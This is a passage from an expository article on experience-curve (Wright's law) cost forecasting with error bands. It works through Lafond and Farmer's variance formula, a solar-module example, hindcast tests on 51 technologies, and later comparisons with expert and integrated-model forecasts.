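# Probabilistic forecasts from experience curves: Lafond and Farmer's version of Wright's law

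## How the method puts error bands on experience curves

An experience curve relates a product's unit cost to its cumulative production, the total made to date. For many products, the unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. This regularity is called Wright's law, after the American aeronautical engineer Theodore P. Wright, and forecasters use it to project the future cost of technologies such as solar panels.

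Wright published the first experience curves in 1936. According to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, he was director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation and plotted the cost of airplanes against their number in the production sequence. The plots looked like straight lines on logarithmic scales, but he had little data, with fewer than 150 airplanes in one case and fewer than 40 in another. *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* states that Wright's hypothesis concerned the cumulative average labour cost. Later researchers fitted the same form to ships, machine tools, specialty chemicals and semiconductors, often using total cost or price instead of labour cost.

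Most forecasts from experience curves extend the line without estimating how far the outcome is likely to fall from it. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017; published in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in 2018), Lafond, Bailey and colleagues derived a formula for that distance and tested it on the past costs of 51 products and technologies. They built on *How predictable is technological progress?*, in which Farmer and Lafond (2015) did the same for a simpler rule in which cost depends only on the date.

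### The two laws in logarithms

Both laws concern constant percentages, and logarithms turn constant percentages into straight lines. Write y for the logarithm of unit cost and x for the logarithm of experience, meaning cumulative production to date. Wright's law is then

y = y₀ + ωx

where y₀ is a constant and ω, the experience exponent, is the percentage change in cost that goes with a one percent change in experience. It is negative when costs fall. A doubling of experience multiplies cost by 2^ω, so the fractional fall per doubling, called the learning rate, is 1 − 2^ω. An exponent of −0.32 gives a learning rate of 20%, the figure that *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) attaches to Wright's airplanes. Early studies of learning curves suggested a fall of about 20% per doubling, though Lafond and colleagues think it almost certain that these early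 examples reflect a sample bias.

The rival regularity generalises Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In the general form, unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year, regardless of how much is produced. The percentage depends on the technology, and y changes by a fixed average step μ per year.

If experience grows at a steady logarithmic rate r, a cost that follows Wright's law with exponent ω also follows Moore's law, changing at a steady yearly rate μ = ωr. The two laws then cannot be distinguished from cost records alone. Lafond and colleagues credit this point to Sahal, who made it in 1979 for curves without noise, and much of their derivation extends it to curves with noise.

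### Why one number is not enough

Farmer and Lafond think point forecasts have limited value unless they are very accurate, and are dangerous when uncertainty is large and people take them too seriously. In one of their examples, a competitor to solar modules costs a third as much today and its price shows no trend, while the price of solar modules falls by about 10% a year. The two median forecasts cross after about 11 years. At that point the chance that solar is cheaper is exactly one half, and how quickly it rises toward certainty afterwards depends on how erratic the two prices are. A planner with only the median forecasts would schedule the switch for year 11 without knowing this probability, on which the decision depends.

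To assign a probability to each outcome, a forecaster must model the errors as well as the trend. Lafond and colleagues modeled the errors differently from the usual practice.

### Shocks that fade and shocks that stay

The usual practice is to regress the level of cost on the level of experience:

y(t) = y₀ + ωx(t) + noise(t)

In this model, each year's noise is independent of the last year's. If a material shortage lifts a product's cost 20% above its curve one year, the best forecast for the next year is back on the curve. Apart from error in the fitted line, a forecast ten years ahead is no less certain than a forecast one year ahead.

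Lafond and colleagues modelled yearly changes instead:

y(t) − y(t−1) = ω[x(t) − x(t−1)] + η(t)

The shock η(t) is a random draw with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the volatility. The equation describes steps, so each shock permanently changes the level of cost. After the shortage, the best guess applies the normal percentage declines to the new, higher cost. Over many years the shocks accumulate, and cost can move far from any fixed curve. Farmer and Lafond's version of generalised Moore's law has the same structure. It is a random walk with drift, in which each year's step is an average μ plus a shock that accumulates.

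The choice between levels and changes greatly affects the width of the band. Two series that both trend over time can fit closely in a levels regression even if they are unrelated, which is called spurious regression. One warning sign is a Durbin–Watson statistic (near 2 when successive residuals are unrelated, near 0 when they are strongly positively correlated) that is lower than R², the share of variance that the regression explains. Lafond and colleagues found this sign in about half of their technologies. The residuals of the levels model also generally had the higher variance, which favoured the model in changes under a test from the econometrician Andrew Harvey. They also found that the residuals from the levels regression generally did not tend to return to zero.

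That last check bears on cointegration, a stable long-run link between two wandering series. If cost and experience were cointegrated, the levels model would be the right one and shocks would fade. Lafond and colleagues say they did not test for this rigorously, because the tests are unreliable on short series and most of theirs are short. They also say that differencing is not a good way to avoid spurious regression here, because experience grows so smoothly that its yearly changes carry little information.

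Older data show the same problem in milder form. Mishina fitted a levels regression to Boeing's wartime output of B-17 bombers and found that direct labour hours fell 27.9% per doubling, with an adjusted R² of 0.92. The Durbin–Watson statistic was 1.11, which is above R² and so passes the check just described, but is low enough to reject independent errors at the 1% level.

Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the model in changes partly for convenience. They wanted one model for every technology, a variance they could write as a formula, and few enough parameters to estimate from a handful of years of data. It would be fair to call the model a reasonable working assumption with some statistical support.

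### Deriving the error variance

X is the yearly change in x and Y is the yearly change in y, so Y = ωX + η. The forecaster has an estimation window of m past pairs of changes and wants to predict the cost at a forecast horizon of τ years.

The first step is to estimate ω by least squares, with a line that passes through the origin. The model has no separate time trend: if experience did not grow, cost would not be expected to change. The estimate is

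ω̂ = ΣXY / ΣX²

with both sums over the m past years. Substituting ωX + η for Y gives

ω̂ − ω = ΣXη / ΣX²

so the estimate misses the true exponent by a weighted sum of past shocks. Each shock has variance σ² and the shocks are independent, which makes the variance of the miss σ²/ΣX².

Next comes the forecast. Let S be the total change in x between now and the target year, which the forecaster takes as known. The forecast starts from today's cost and moves along the estimated slope:

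forecast of y(t+τ) = y(t) + ω̂S

The actual value will be y(t) + ωS plus the sum of the τ shocks still to come. Subtracting one from the other leaves

error = (ω − ω̂)S + (sum of τ future shocks)

The first part comes from not knowing the exponent and depends only on past shocks. The second would remain even if the exponent were known perfectly. Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add:

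error variance = σ²[τ + S² / ΣX²]

If experience grows at the same steady rate r in the past and the future, then S = τr and ΣX² = mr². The growth rate cancels, and the formula shrinks to

error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

Farmer and Lafond had already obtained this expression for generalised Moore's law, where the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift. They credit a more general form to Sampson in 1991. The standard deviation from accumulated shocks grows with the square root of the horizon, whereas the standard deviation from error in the estimated slope grows in proportion to the horizon. The two contributions are equal when τ = m, so error in the slope accounts for half the variance when a forecast looks as many years ahead as there are past changes in the data.

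The forecaster also has to estimate σ from the same m changes, which gives the error distribution fatter tails (a Student's t in place of a normal). In Farmer and Lafond's version, estimating σ also raises the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated volatility, by a factor of (m−1)/(m−3). This factor is 2 with five changes but only 1.05 with 40, which is small enough to ignore.

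### When growth is uneven

Unlike the short formula, the longer one keeps S² and ΣX², which shows that erratic growth in past experience makes the estimate of ω more precise. Erratic growth increases ΣX², and a slope is easier to estimate when the points are spread out. Wright's law should therefore beat Moore's law most clearly for products whose experience has grown erratically.

Such products are scarce, partly because experience is a running total, which smooths out yearly swings in production. Lafond and colleagues show that if production grows at an average logarithmic rate g with volatility σ_q, the variance of yearly growth in experience is approximately σ_q² tanh(g/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. For production growing at 10% a year, experience is less than a quarter as volatile as production.

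Future growth also affects the width of the error bands. If production grows twice as fast as it did in the past, S doubles and the slope term quadruples. This is awkward for policy, because an error in ω affects the forecast most when there is a deliberate push to expand production, which is also when Wright's law offers something that Moore's law lacks.

### Shocks that carry over

So far each year's shock has been independent of the last. In practice a bad year often spills into the next, and yearly averages of a price that moves continuously can produce the same pattern by themselves. Lafond and colleagues allow for this by letting a share ρ of one year's shock u reappear in the following year's change:

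y(t) − y(t−1) = ω[x(t) − x(t−1)] + u(t) + ρu(t−1)

A shock of size 1 now ends up moving cost by 1 + ρ. Over a long horizon the variance per year is accordingly (1+ρ)² times the variance of u, while the yearly changes from which the forecaster estimates σ² show only 1 + ρ² times that variance. The ratio is the correction:

error variance ≈ σ² × (1+ρ)²/(1+ρ²) × (τ + τ²/m)

The approximation holds when τ and m are both well above 1 and experience grows steadily. The point forecast stays the same, but the band widens. With ρ = 0.19, Lafond and colleagues' average across their technologies, the variance multiplier is 1.37, which makes the band about 17% wider on the logarithmic scale.

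The full formula keeps count of every shock separately. Number the past changes from 1 to m, and let H(j) = −S·X(j)/ΣX² be the weight with which the shock in past change j enters the forecast through the estimated slope. Then the error variance is σ²/(1+ρ²) times the sum of these terms:

- ρ²H(1)², for the shock just before the window opens
- (H(j) + ρH(j+1))², added up over j from 1 to m−1
- (H(m) + ρ)², for the latest shock, which affects both the slope and next year's cost
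- (τ−1)(1+ρ)² + 1, for the shocks still to come

The formula in the 2017 manuscript's derivation is the one to program, because the version restated for the solar forecast has ρ² instead of ρ in the second of these terms.

### Solar modules ten years ahead

Lafond and colleagues applied the method to the inflation-adjusted price of photovoltaic modules (solar panels). Their 41 yearly observations gave m = 40 changes. They estimated ω = −0.380, annual growth in log experience of 0.318, and σ = 0.145.

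The exponent implies a learning rate of 1 − 2^−0.38, or 23%. The paper mistakenly calls this figure the "progress ratio", which could mislead readers who know the term. The progress ratio is normally the fraction of the cost that remains after cumulative production doubles, here 77%.

Over a ten-year horizon, log experience rises by 3.18, which means experience grows by a factor of 24, or about four and a half doublings. The expected change in log price is −0.380 × 3.18 = −1.208. Since exp(−1.208) ≈ 0.30, the median forecast is 30% of the starting price.

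The band's width depends on the bracket τ + τ²/m, which is 10 + 100/40 = 12.5. Multiplying this by σ² = 0.0210 and by the autocorrelation factor of 1.37 gives a variance of 0.359 and a standard deviation of 0.60. A 95% prediction interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of −1.208, from −2.38 to −0.03. This corresponds to prices between 0.09 and 0.97 of the starting level, so the median forecast is a 70% fall, but the interval includes falls from 3% to 91%.

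The table repeats the calculation with other inputs. Prices are fractions of the starting price, and σ and ρ are the same throughout.

| Horizon | Past changes used | Growth of experience | Bracket | Median price | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 40 | 0.318 a year | 5.6 | 0.55 | 0.25 to 1.20 |
| 10 years | 40 | 0.318 a year | 12.5 | 0.30 | 0.09 to 0.97 |
| 20 years | 40 | 0.318 a year | 30 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.55 |
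| 10 years | 5 | 0.318 a year | 30 | 0.30 | 0.05 to 1.84 |
| 10 years | 40 | 0.159 a year | 10.6 | 0.55 | 0.19 to 1.61 |

Cutting the record from 40 changes to five raises the bracketed term from 12.5 to 30, the same increase as doubling the horizon. Error in the estimated slope then accounts for two thirds of the variance, compared with a fifth for the full record. The table still understates the uncertainty for the short record, because it uses the normal distribution and treats σ as known, although an estimate of σ from five changes would be very uncertain.

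The solar band depends on several choices that could have been made differently. Solar's own data have almost no autocorrelation (the estimate is −0.019), so the multiplier comes entirely from other technologies. Without the multiplier, the ten-year interval would be 0.11 to 0.82. The assumption that past growth was steady matters much less. Growth in solar's experience fluctuated, with a volatility of 0.133 a year, but allowing for that lowers the bracket only from 12.5 to about 12.1.

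The central figure is a median. The mean is higher, at about 0.36 of the starting price, because a price can end up further above the median, in dollars, than below it. Farmer and Lafond prefer the median partly because it can be calculated without estimating the variance. At very long horizons, uncertainty about the slope also eventually makes the mean grow without limit.

Moore's law gives nearly the same forecast for solar. It uses the average yearly change in log price, which was −0.1213, while Wright's law multiplies ω by the growth of experience to get −0.1209. The volatility was 0.153 for Moore's law and 0.145 for Wright's law, so Wright's law gives a slightly narrower band. This comparison overstates the advantage of Wright's law, because its forecast was given the future path of production and didn't have to predict it.

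### A band that takes production as given

All the intervals above are conditional forecasts, which assume that experience follows a stated path and don't allow for the chance that it follows another. For solar, Lafond and colleagues assumed that experience would keep growing at exactly its past rate. They chose this path to make the comparison with Moore's law clean, and noted that most of the energy literature expected deployment to slow down. If experience grows half as fast, as in the last row of the table, the median price after ten years is 0.55 instead of 0.30, and the interval extends well above today's price.

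Later work by some of the same researchers shows how uncertain production can be. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) forecast a 90% probability that solar will supply between 18 and 290 petawatt-hours of electricity in 2050. The top of that range is 16 times the bottom. If cumulative production varied by the same factor, an exponent of −0.38 would change the median price of modules by a factor of nearly three, even without cost shocks.

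Conditioning the forecast on a given path of future production makes it useful to a government or company that sets production itself, provided that production drives cost. Everyone else has to forecast production first and include the uncertainty of that forecast in the price forecast.

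## Tests on the past costs of 51 technologies

Forecasters usually check a formula for forecast error by hindcasting. They make a forecast from a past date, using only the cost data available then, and compare it with what followed. Repeating this for many dates and products gives a distribution of actual errors to compare with the predicted one. Two studies had tested simpler versions of the idea before Lafond and colleagues did this for Wright's law.

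### Six rules and 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six rules for predicting unit cost. Four were Wright's law, generalised Moore's law, Wright's law with a one-year lag, and Goddard's rule, which ties cost to the current year's output, as economies of scale would. The other two were Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's rule, which combines annual output with earlier cumulative production, and Nordhaus's, which adds a time trend to Wright's law.

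Their 62 technologies each had between 10 and 39 years of unbroken records. At each past date, they fitted every rule to all the earlier data by a regression in levels, then forecast the later years. The Nordhaus hybrid fitted the past well but forecast so erratically that they dropped it. The other five rules produced 37,745 forecast errors.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. Nagy and colleagues measured error by the square root of the absolute error in log cost, because it grew linearly with the forecast horizon. Under every rule it started between 0.16 and 0.19 and rose by about 0.025 a year, so a typical log error was roughly eleven times as large at 20 years as at one. Goddard's rule did worse at short horizons, while the Sinclair hybrid and, to a lesser extent, Moore's law did worse at long ones. These differences were all small; errors varied about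 ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

Lafond and colleagues later pointed out that this kind of comparison ranks the rules but doesn't show whether an error is large or small. A forecast that misses by 35% after one year is ordinary for DRAM memory chips, whose yearly changes in log price have a standard deviation of 0.38, but would be extraordinary for milk, for which the standard deviation is 0.023.

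### Errors on a common scale

Farmer and Lafond dealt with this by dividing each error by the volatility estimated from the same few years as the forecast, and then by the growth in error that their formula predicts for that horizon. If their version of Moore's law is right, the rescaled errors should follow the same Student's t distribution for every technology and horizon. They tested this on 53 technologies, basing each forecast on five yearly changes, and obtained 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

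The errors fell close to one curve and grew with the horizon at about the predicted rate, but only when the model let shocks carry over from year to year. With independent shocks, the model predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones. Farmer and Lafond chose an autocorrelation of ρ = 0.63 to match the errors, and this value passed their statistical test (p-values of 0.16 to 0.21). The average autocorrelation in the cost series, 0.25, failed the test (p-values of 0.001 to 0.011). Progress also tended to be slower than forecast at long horizons, although the bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years.

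Farmer and Lafond also lengthened the estimation window from 4 yearly changes to 16, and the forecast errors shrank about as much as they would if each technology's trend were constant. If trends had changed often, the older data would have added error to the forecasts. I think this is the best evidence in either study that the trends are stable enough to extrapolate.

### The data behind the 2018 test

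Lafond and colleagues took most of their data from the Santa Fe Institute's performance curve database, which Béla Nagy and collaborators compiled largely from published experience curves. They started with the 53 technologies in the earlier study and dropped DNA sequencing, because it lacked production data, and electric ranges, because their production did not grow. Their table also lists ethylene glycol instead of the earlier study's concentrating solar power, and they do not explain the change.

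Of the 51 series, 40 are chemicals or metals, many of them from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group. The other 11 include solar modules, wind turbines, hard disks, beer and milk. Aluminium and low-density polyethylene still have two near-duplicate series each.

Few of the records go back to the start of production, so Lafond and colleagues had to estimate the missing experience. They assumed that production had always grown at its average observed rate. Summing all the earlier years then gives

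initial experience = first recorded year's output / yearly growth rate

A product growing at 10% a year is assumed to start with experience equal to ten years' worth of its first recorded annual output, and one growing at 1% with a hundred years' worth. For slow-growing products, this estimate of earlier output dominates the result. Milk's exponent is −2.59, which implies that its cost falls by 83% each time experience doubles, but at its growth rate a doubling takes about a century. Lafond and colleagues call this way of estimating experience largely untested.

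### Forecasts from six years of data

Each forecast used six years of data, which give five yearly changes (m = 5), and extended up to 20 years ahead. The window then moved forward a year for the next set of forecasts. The aim was to test the error formula, so the windows were kept short to allow many forecasts, even though this made the forecasts poor. All the forecasts used the actual future path of production.

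Lafond and colleagues divided every error by the standard deviation that their formula predicts and pooled the results. In theory the pooled errors follow a Student's t distribution, but with only five changes per window this is a rough approximation. The errors are also far from independent. Forecasts made in successive years share four of their five yearly changes, and their forecast periods also overlap, so one unusual decade can cause large errors in dozens of forecasts.

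For a fairer test, Lafond and colleagues generated artificial cost histories from their model, with the same structure as the real data, and ran the same overlapping hindcasts on them. They repeated this many times to see how far the pooled errors could differ from theory by chance if the model were true. With ρ = 0.19, they judged the real errors compatible with the model, both in their average size at each horizon and in their overall distribution.

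The evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because a few long series supply most of them. The series lengths in their table imply about 6,000 forecasts. Milk, with 78 years of data, supplies a fifth of these, and the six longest series together supply about 60%. Only seven technologies have records long enough for a 20-year forecast, and milk accounts for more than 40% of the forecasts at that horizon. Milk is also one of two series that measure performance instead of cost. It is somewhat reassuring that, in the earlier study, Farmer and Lafond found their results qualitatively unchanged when they gave each technology equal weight.

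### Why Wright's law barely won

To compare the two laws, Lafond and colleagues divided both sets of errors by the same volatility. The errors were highly correlated. When Moore's law forecast too low a cost, Wright's law usually did too, and by a similar amount. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, even though it had future production as an input, and its advantage was mostly at the longest horizons, where there are few forecasts. An earlier study by Alberth, which measured horizons in doublings of production instead of years, had found experience curves vastly superior to a time trend.

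The near-tie follows from Sahal's identity, ω = μ / r, which holds when cost and experience both follow steady trends. Nagy and colleagues found that the measured exponents lay close to this ratio across their 62 technologies. Much of this agreement is arithmetic, because when experience grows by the same amount every year, the least-squares estimate of ω is the average change in log cost divided by that amount, whether or not production has anything to do with cost. The match is looser where growth was erratic. For polystyrene, the ratio is −0.29 and the estimate is −0.16.

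Experience rarely grows erratically because it smooths out the swings in production. Lafond and colleagues approximated the remaining variance as σ_q² tanh(g/2), which works well for some products. For DRAM, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.139, close to the measured 0.133. For wind turbines, whose production was much more volatile, it gives 0.23 against a measured 0.34. Zadourian and Klümper (2017) showed in *Exact probability distribution function for the volatility of cumulative production* that the approximation holds only when σ_q, the volatility of production, is small. The true volatility of experience is higher than the formula gives at intermediate values of σ_q and lower at large values.

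In more than half of the 51 series, the standard deviation of yearly growth in log experience is 0.012 or less, so log experience rises almost linearly with time. Only the other series could show a clear difference between Wright's law and a steady time trend. The table lists the nine series in which that standard deviation exceeds 0.1, with the volatility of log cost that each law leaves unexplained over the full record.

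| Product | Volatility of production | Volatility of experience | Unexplained by Moore's law | Unexplained by Wright's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser diodes | 0.823 | 0.633 | 0.202 | 0.227 |
| Wind turbines | 0.570 | 0.337 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| Primary magnesium | 0.634 | 0.211 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| Titanium sponge | 0.518 | 0.196 | 0.099 | 0.075 |
| Polystyrene | 0.361 | 0.149 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
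| Solar modules | 0.202 | 0.133 | 0.153 | 0.145 |
| DRAM | 0.253 | 0.133 | 0.383 | 0.380 |
| Hard disks | 0.307 | 0.128 | 0.314 | 0.364 |
| Transistors | 0.157 | 0.122 | 0.240 | 0.226 |

Wright's law fits better in five of the nine series and worse in four, though the difference is negligible for magnesium and DRAM. The sample is small and the comparison tests fits rather than forecasts, but it shows no clear advantage for Wright's law, even in the series where it was most likely to have one.

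Deciding between the two laws would need more products whose output stopped growing exponentially than Nagy and colleagues had. Such cases should become more common, since Wagenvoort and colleagues found that growth eventually levelled off in the 120 mature technologies they studied. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) expect the two laws' forecasts to differ once the growth of solar and wind slows, and they consider the choice between the laws an open question.

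### How well calibrated are the bands?

The width of the bands depends on ρ, and the evidence for a value of 0.19 is weak. Lafond and colleagues estimated ρ separately for each technology, discarded nine estimates that were nearly 1 or −1 as signs of a misspecified model, and averaged the rest. The remaining estimates ranged from −0.57 for hard disks to 0.91 for one of the polyethylene series. They were also based on the full records, including the years that the hindcasts were supposed to predict. The test was therefore not wholly out of sample, though the hindsight was mild because the technologies shared a single value of ρ.

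When Lafond and colleagues instead looked for the ρ that best matched the forecast errors, they got values around 0.4. They preferred the average for simplicity, and noted that the matched value was biased and changed with the window and the maximum horizon. They took that instability as a sign that the model is misspecified or that its parameters drift over time. In the earlier work on Moore's law, matching the errors had also given a higher value than averaging, and the average had failed the test.

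Moving from 0.19 to 0.4 raises the variance multiplier from 1.37 to 1.69 and widens the bands by about 11% on the logarithmic scale. If 0.4 is right, a nominal 95% band calculated with 0.19 would contain about 92% of outcomes. For solar modules, the top of the ten-year interval would rise from 0.97 to 1.10 times the starting price, so the interval would include a price increase. This error is tolerable for most planning, but the wider band is safer for a user who cares about the tails.

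The model could pass this test without being true. In a footnote, Lafond and colleagues say they tried only to show that the errors are compatible with their model, and did not examine whether a spurious experience curve could also have produced them. It probably could, because the two laws make nearly the same errors on these data, so costs that depended only on the date would be likely to pass as well. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) describes its forecasting methods as "statistically validated by backtesting on more than 50 technologies". The backtests support that description for the size of the errors, but they don't show whether extra production would lower costs.

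### Survivors, prices and broken trends

The sample is biased towards technologies that improved. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their full records, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity. Lafond and colleagues inherited this selection. A forecaster in the past could not have applied the filter, because it depends on what happened later. The filter tends to remove products whose early progress stalled or reversed, for which forecasts would have been too optimistic.

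The economist William Nordhaus raised a broader objection in Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors*: "History is written only about the victors." Technologies that fail in the market leave no long cost record, so they aren't in the database. The tests therefore offer little guidance on very young technologies, which may still fail.

Many series use prices because costs were unavailable. A price includes a profit margin, and a firm that expects its costs to fall may sell below cost early to win customers. Price and cost then decline at different rates, and the estimated exponent describes the price. Products also change in quality, as television sets did. Farmer and Lafond argue that such flaws mostly add noise, so cleaner data would make the forecasts more accurate. Their argument is plausible for random flaws, but less so for pricing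 strategies that push many series in the same direction.

Trends can also break. Farmer and Lafond reply that their data contain several clear breaks, which they did not model but which are already included in the measured errors. They argue that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible. This is a good reply for the average error. Breaks may also explain why matching the errors took a higher ρ than the cost series themselves showed, since ρ could reflect breaks as well as shocks that carry over.

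However, it protects a forecaster only if future breaks resemble those in the sample, and many of these records are so short that they may not include one. The median series is about 15 years long. The chemical series from the 1972 book end before the 1973 oil shock, which sharply raised the price of the industry's main raw material.

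## Later outcomes, rival forecasts and the question of cause

Hindcasts test a method on data researchers already have. Forecasts published in advance are a stricter test, but few are old enough to score. Solar modules are the best case, because one published error band can now be compared with ten years of later prices, eight of them from after publication.

### Solar modules after 2013

Farmer and Lafond started their Moore's law forecast from the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt of capacity. From 33 yearly changes, they estimated a drift of −0.10 a year in log price and a volatility of 0.15. They used an autocorrelation of 0.63, which had matched their hindcast errors. Their median forecast for 2023 is 30 cents in 2013 dollars, with a 95% interval from about 7 cents to $1.30.

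Baumgärtner and Farmer put the typical module cost in 2023 at $260 per kilowatt, or 26 cents a watt, in 2020 dollars. US consumer prices rose by about 11% between 2013 and 2020, so this is about 23 cents in 2013 dollars. That is 22% below the median forecast, a gap of only a third of a standard deviation on the logarithmic scale.

Farmer and Lafond also estimated a roughly 5% probability that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Over 17 years the expected fall in log price is 1.7 and the standard deviation is about 1.05, so an unchanged price would be 1.6 standard deviations above the median. The forecast period has four years left, but the 2023 price would have to rise 3.5-fold by 2030 to reach its 2013 level. If the same drift, volatility and autocorrelation still apply, the chance of such a rise, calculated from 2023, is about one in 2,000.

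The Wright's law forecast is harder to score because it is based on the assumption that experience would grow 24-fold in ten years. Worldwide solar capacity grew only about elevenfold, from about 140 gigawatts at the end of 2013 to roughly 1,500 at the end of 2023. The table applies both methods to the 2013 price.

| Forecast for 2023 | Growth of experience | Median | 95% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
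| Moore's law | not used | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.30 | $0.23 |
| Wright's law, assumed growth | 24-fold | $0.24 | $0.08 to $0.79 | $0.23 |
| Wright's law, actual growth | about 11-fold | $0.33 | $0.11 to $1.01 | $0.23 |

The median of 24 cents is very close to the outcome because two errors cancelled. Capacity grew more slowly than assumed, and the price fell by about 30% per doubling instead of 23%. The fair comparison is with the last row, where the outcome is 29% below the median. Even this comparison is closer to a consistency check than a test of a forecast, because the Wright's law parameters come from a 2017 manuscript and may reflect some prices from after 2013.

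The outcome for a single technology can't distinguish a well-calibrated interval from one that is much too wide. The Moore's law interval spans a factor of 19, and one a third as wide on the logarithmic scale would still have contained the outcome. The choice of price also matters, because Chinese modules cost about a sixth as much as modules in protected markets such as Japan, according to Baumgärtner and Farmer.

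### Experts against models

The main alternative to extrapolation is to ask experts. Farmer and Lafond thought forecasters should use both, but they noted that expert forecasts of US nuclear power costs had been too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. They also thought that individual experts' ranges for the cost of solar electricity looked narrow compared with their own range, which covered only modules.

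Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) systematically compared the two approaches in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They generated forecasts from various past dates and checked them against observed costs in 2019. The expert forecasts came from elicitations, structured surveys of specialists. The four statistical models predicted cost from either deployment or time. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the six technologies as nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two types of electrolysis cell, which use electricity to split water.

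The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to it for five of the six technologies. However, the forecast horizons were only ten years or less, and some expert forecasts did include the observed value. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the researchers warned against concluding that models are better for all or most technologies.

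Both approaches were too pessimistic, with medians above the observed cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues attribute this to structural change across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. Chance could also explain the result. If the technologies were independent and each median were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least five of the six would be too high 11% of the time. The technologies are in fact correlated, which makes such a result more likely. The hindcasts on Moore's law, which used an older and broader sample, erred in the opposite direction at long horizons. A forecaster who shifted every median downwards because of the 2019 results would be relying on one decade in one sector.

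The experts' narrow ranges are probably the finding more likely to hold up. When Meng and colleagues forecast 2030 costs for ten technologies, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'. Experts may be more useful if they answer a different question. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method by Sievert and colleagues, who asked specialists to rate how complex a design is and how much it needs customising. They then used the learning rates of existing technologies with similar ratings. For concentrating solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. This could help with technologies too new to have the cost record that the experience-curve method needs.

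### A floor under the cost of wind

Modules are only one part of the cost of solar electricity, and a single curve fitted to total cost assumes that all the parts follow one trend. Baumgärtner and Farmer tested this assumption with about 20,000 data points on national costs, covering 65 countries for solar and 68 for onshore wind. They worked with the levelised cost of electricity, the average cost of a unit of electricity over a plant's life:

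levelised cost = (investment × capital recovery factor + yearly operating cost) / yearly output

The capital recovery factor is the share of the investment that the owner must pay back to investors each year, including their return. The investment consists of the main equipment (the solar module or wind turbine) and the balance of system, which includes all remaining equipment, installation and permits.

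For solar, the costs of both parts of the investment have fallen by about 12% a year. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year, but the average balance-of-system cost of wind has not fallen in almost three decades. If these trends continue, turbines will make up a shrinking share of the cost of wind power, and the total will approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. The forecast for 2050 is $43 per megawatt-hour.

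With the average financing costs, operating costs and output of the countries in the 2022 data, each $100 of investment per kilowatt adds about $5.70 per megawatt-hour to the cost of wind power. The floor is therefore equivalent to roughly $600 per kilowatt of investment that does not get cheaper. A simplified example, with numbers chosen to match the 2050 forecast, shows the effect of using a single curve, which has no floor. Suppose wind power costs $57 per megawatt-hour today, with $22 for turbines and $35 for everything else, and only the turbines get cheaper. If turbine costs fall 4% a year for 25 years, they reach $8 and the total is $43. Wind investment costs as a whole have fallen by about 3% a year, and applying that rate to the full $57 gives $27, well below the floor.

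Baumgärtner and Farmer tested the wind result by repeatedly withholding the latest data and forecasting them. The differences between forecasts and outcomes were not statistically significant. The floor is still an extrapolation, and a slow decline in balance-of-system costs would be hard to detect because these costs vary between countries with a standard deviation of about $400 per kilowatt. Baumgärtner and Farmer attribute the flat trend to the growth in turbine size, which makes turbines cheaper per unit of capacity but harder to install. If they are right, turbine and balance-of-system costs are linked, and installation could become cheaper once turbines stop growing.

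The same problem occurs with other technologies. *The structure of technological learning* finds that projections for water-splitting equipment differ materially, even at the same learning rate, depending on whether regions, design variants and cost components share one curve or have their own. An error band around a single curve does not include this uncertainty.

For solar, the choice between the two laws matters more than the choice of components. Moore's law gives a median of about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. Wright's law would give the same figure if deployment kept growing exponentially, but at current rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth has to slow before then. Under plausible deployment scenarios, Wright's law gives $12 to $15. Baumgärtner and Farmer consider this difference small compared with the uncertainty of either forecast.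 But it affects how solar compares with wind, whose forecast hardly changes. In 2050, solar would be about five times cheaper than wind under Moore's law and about three times cheaper under Wright's.

Baumgärtner and Farmer also compared their forecasts with around 570 scenarios from 13 integrated assessment models. These models combine the economy, the energy system and the climate, and UN climate reports use them widely. For solar investment costs in 2040, 85% of the scenarios were above the forecast median and none fell below the forecast's 15th percentile. Several scenarios had less solar capacity in 2040 than is already operating. Most of the cost gap came from the scenarios' outdated starting costs, and once Baumgärtner and Farmer corrected these, their median agreed well with most scenarios. For wind, the scenarios were already spread fairly evenly around the median.

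Their paper's estimate that China accounts for only 0.05% of the fall in solar costs is misleading. They divide a fivefold reduction since 2006 by a total reduction of 10,000-fold since 1957. Successive reductions multiply, so it is more natural to compare them on the logarithmic scale that the forecasts use, where a fivefold reduction is about 17% of the total decline.

### Forecasting deployment

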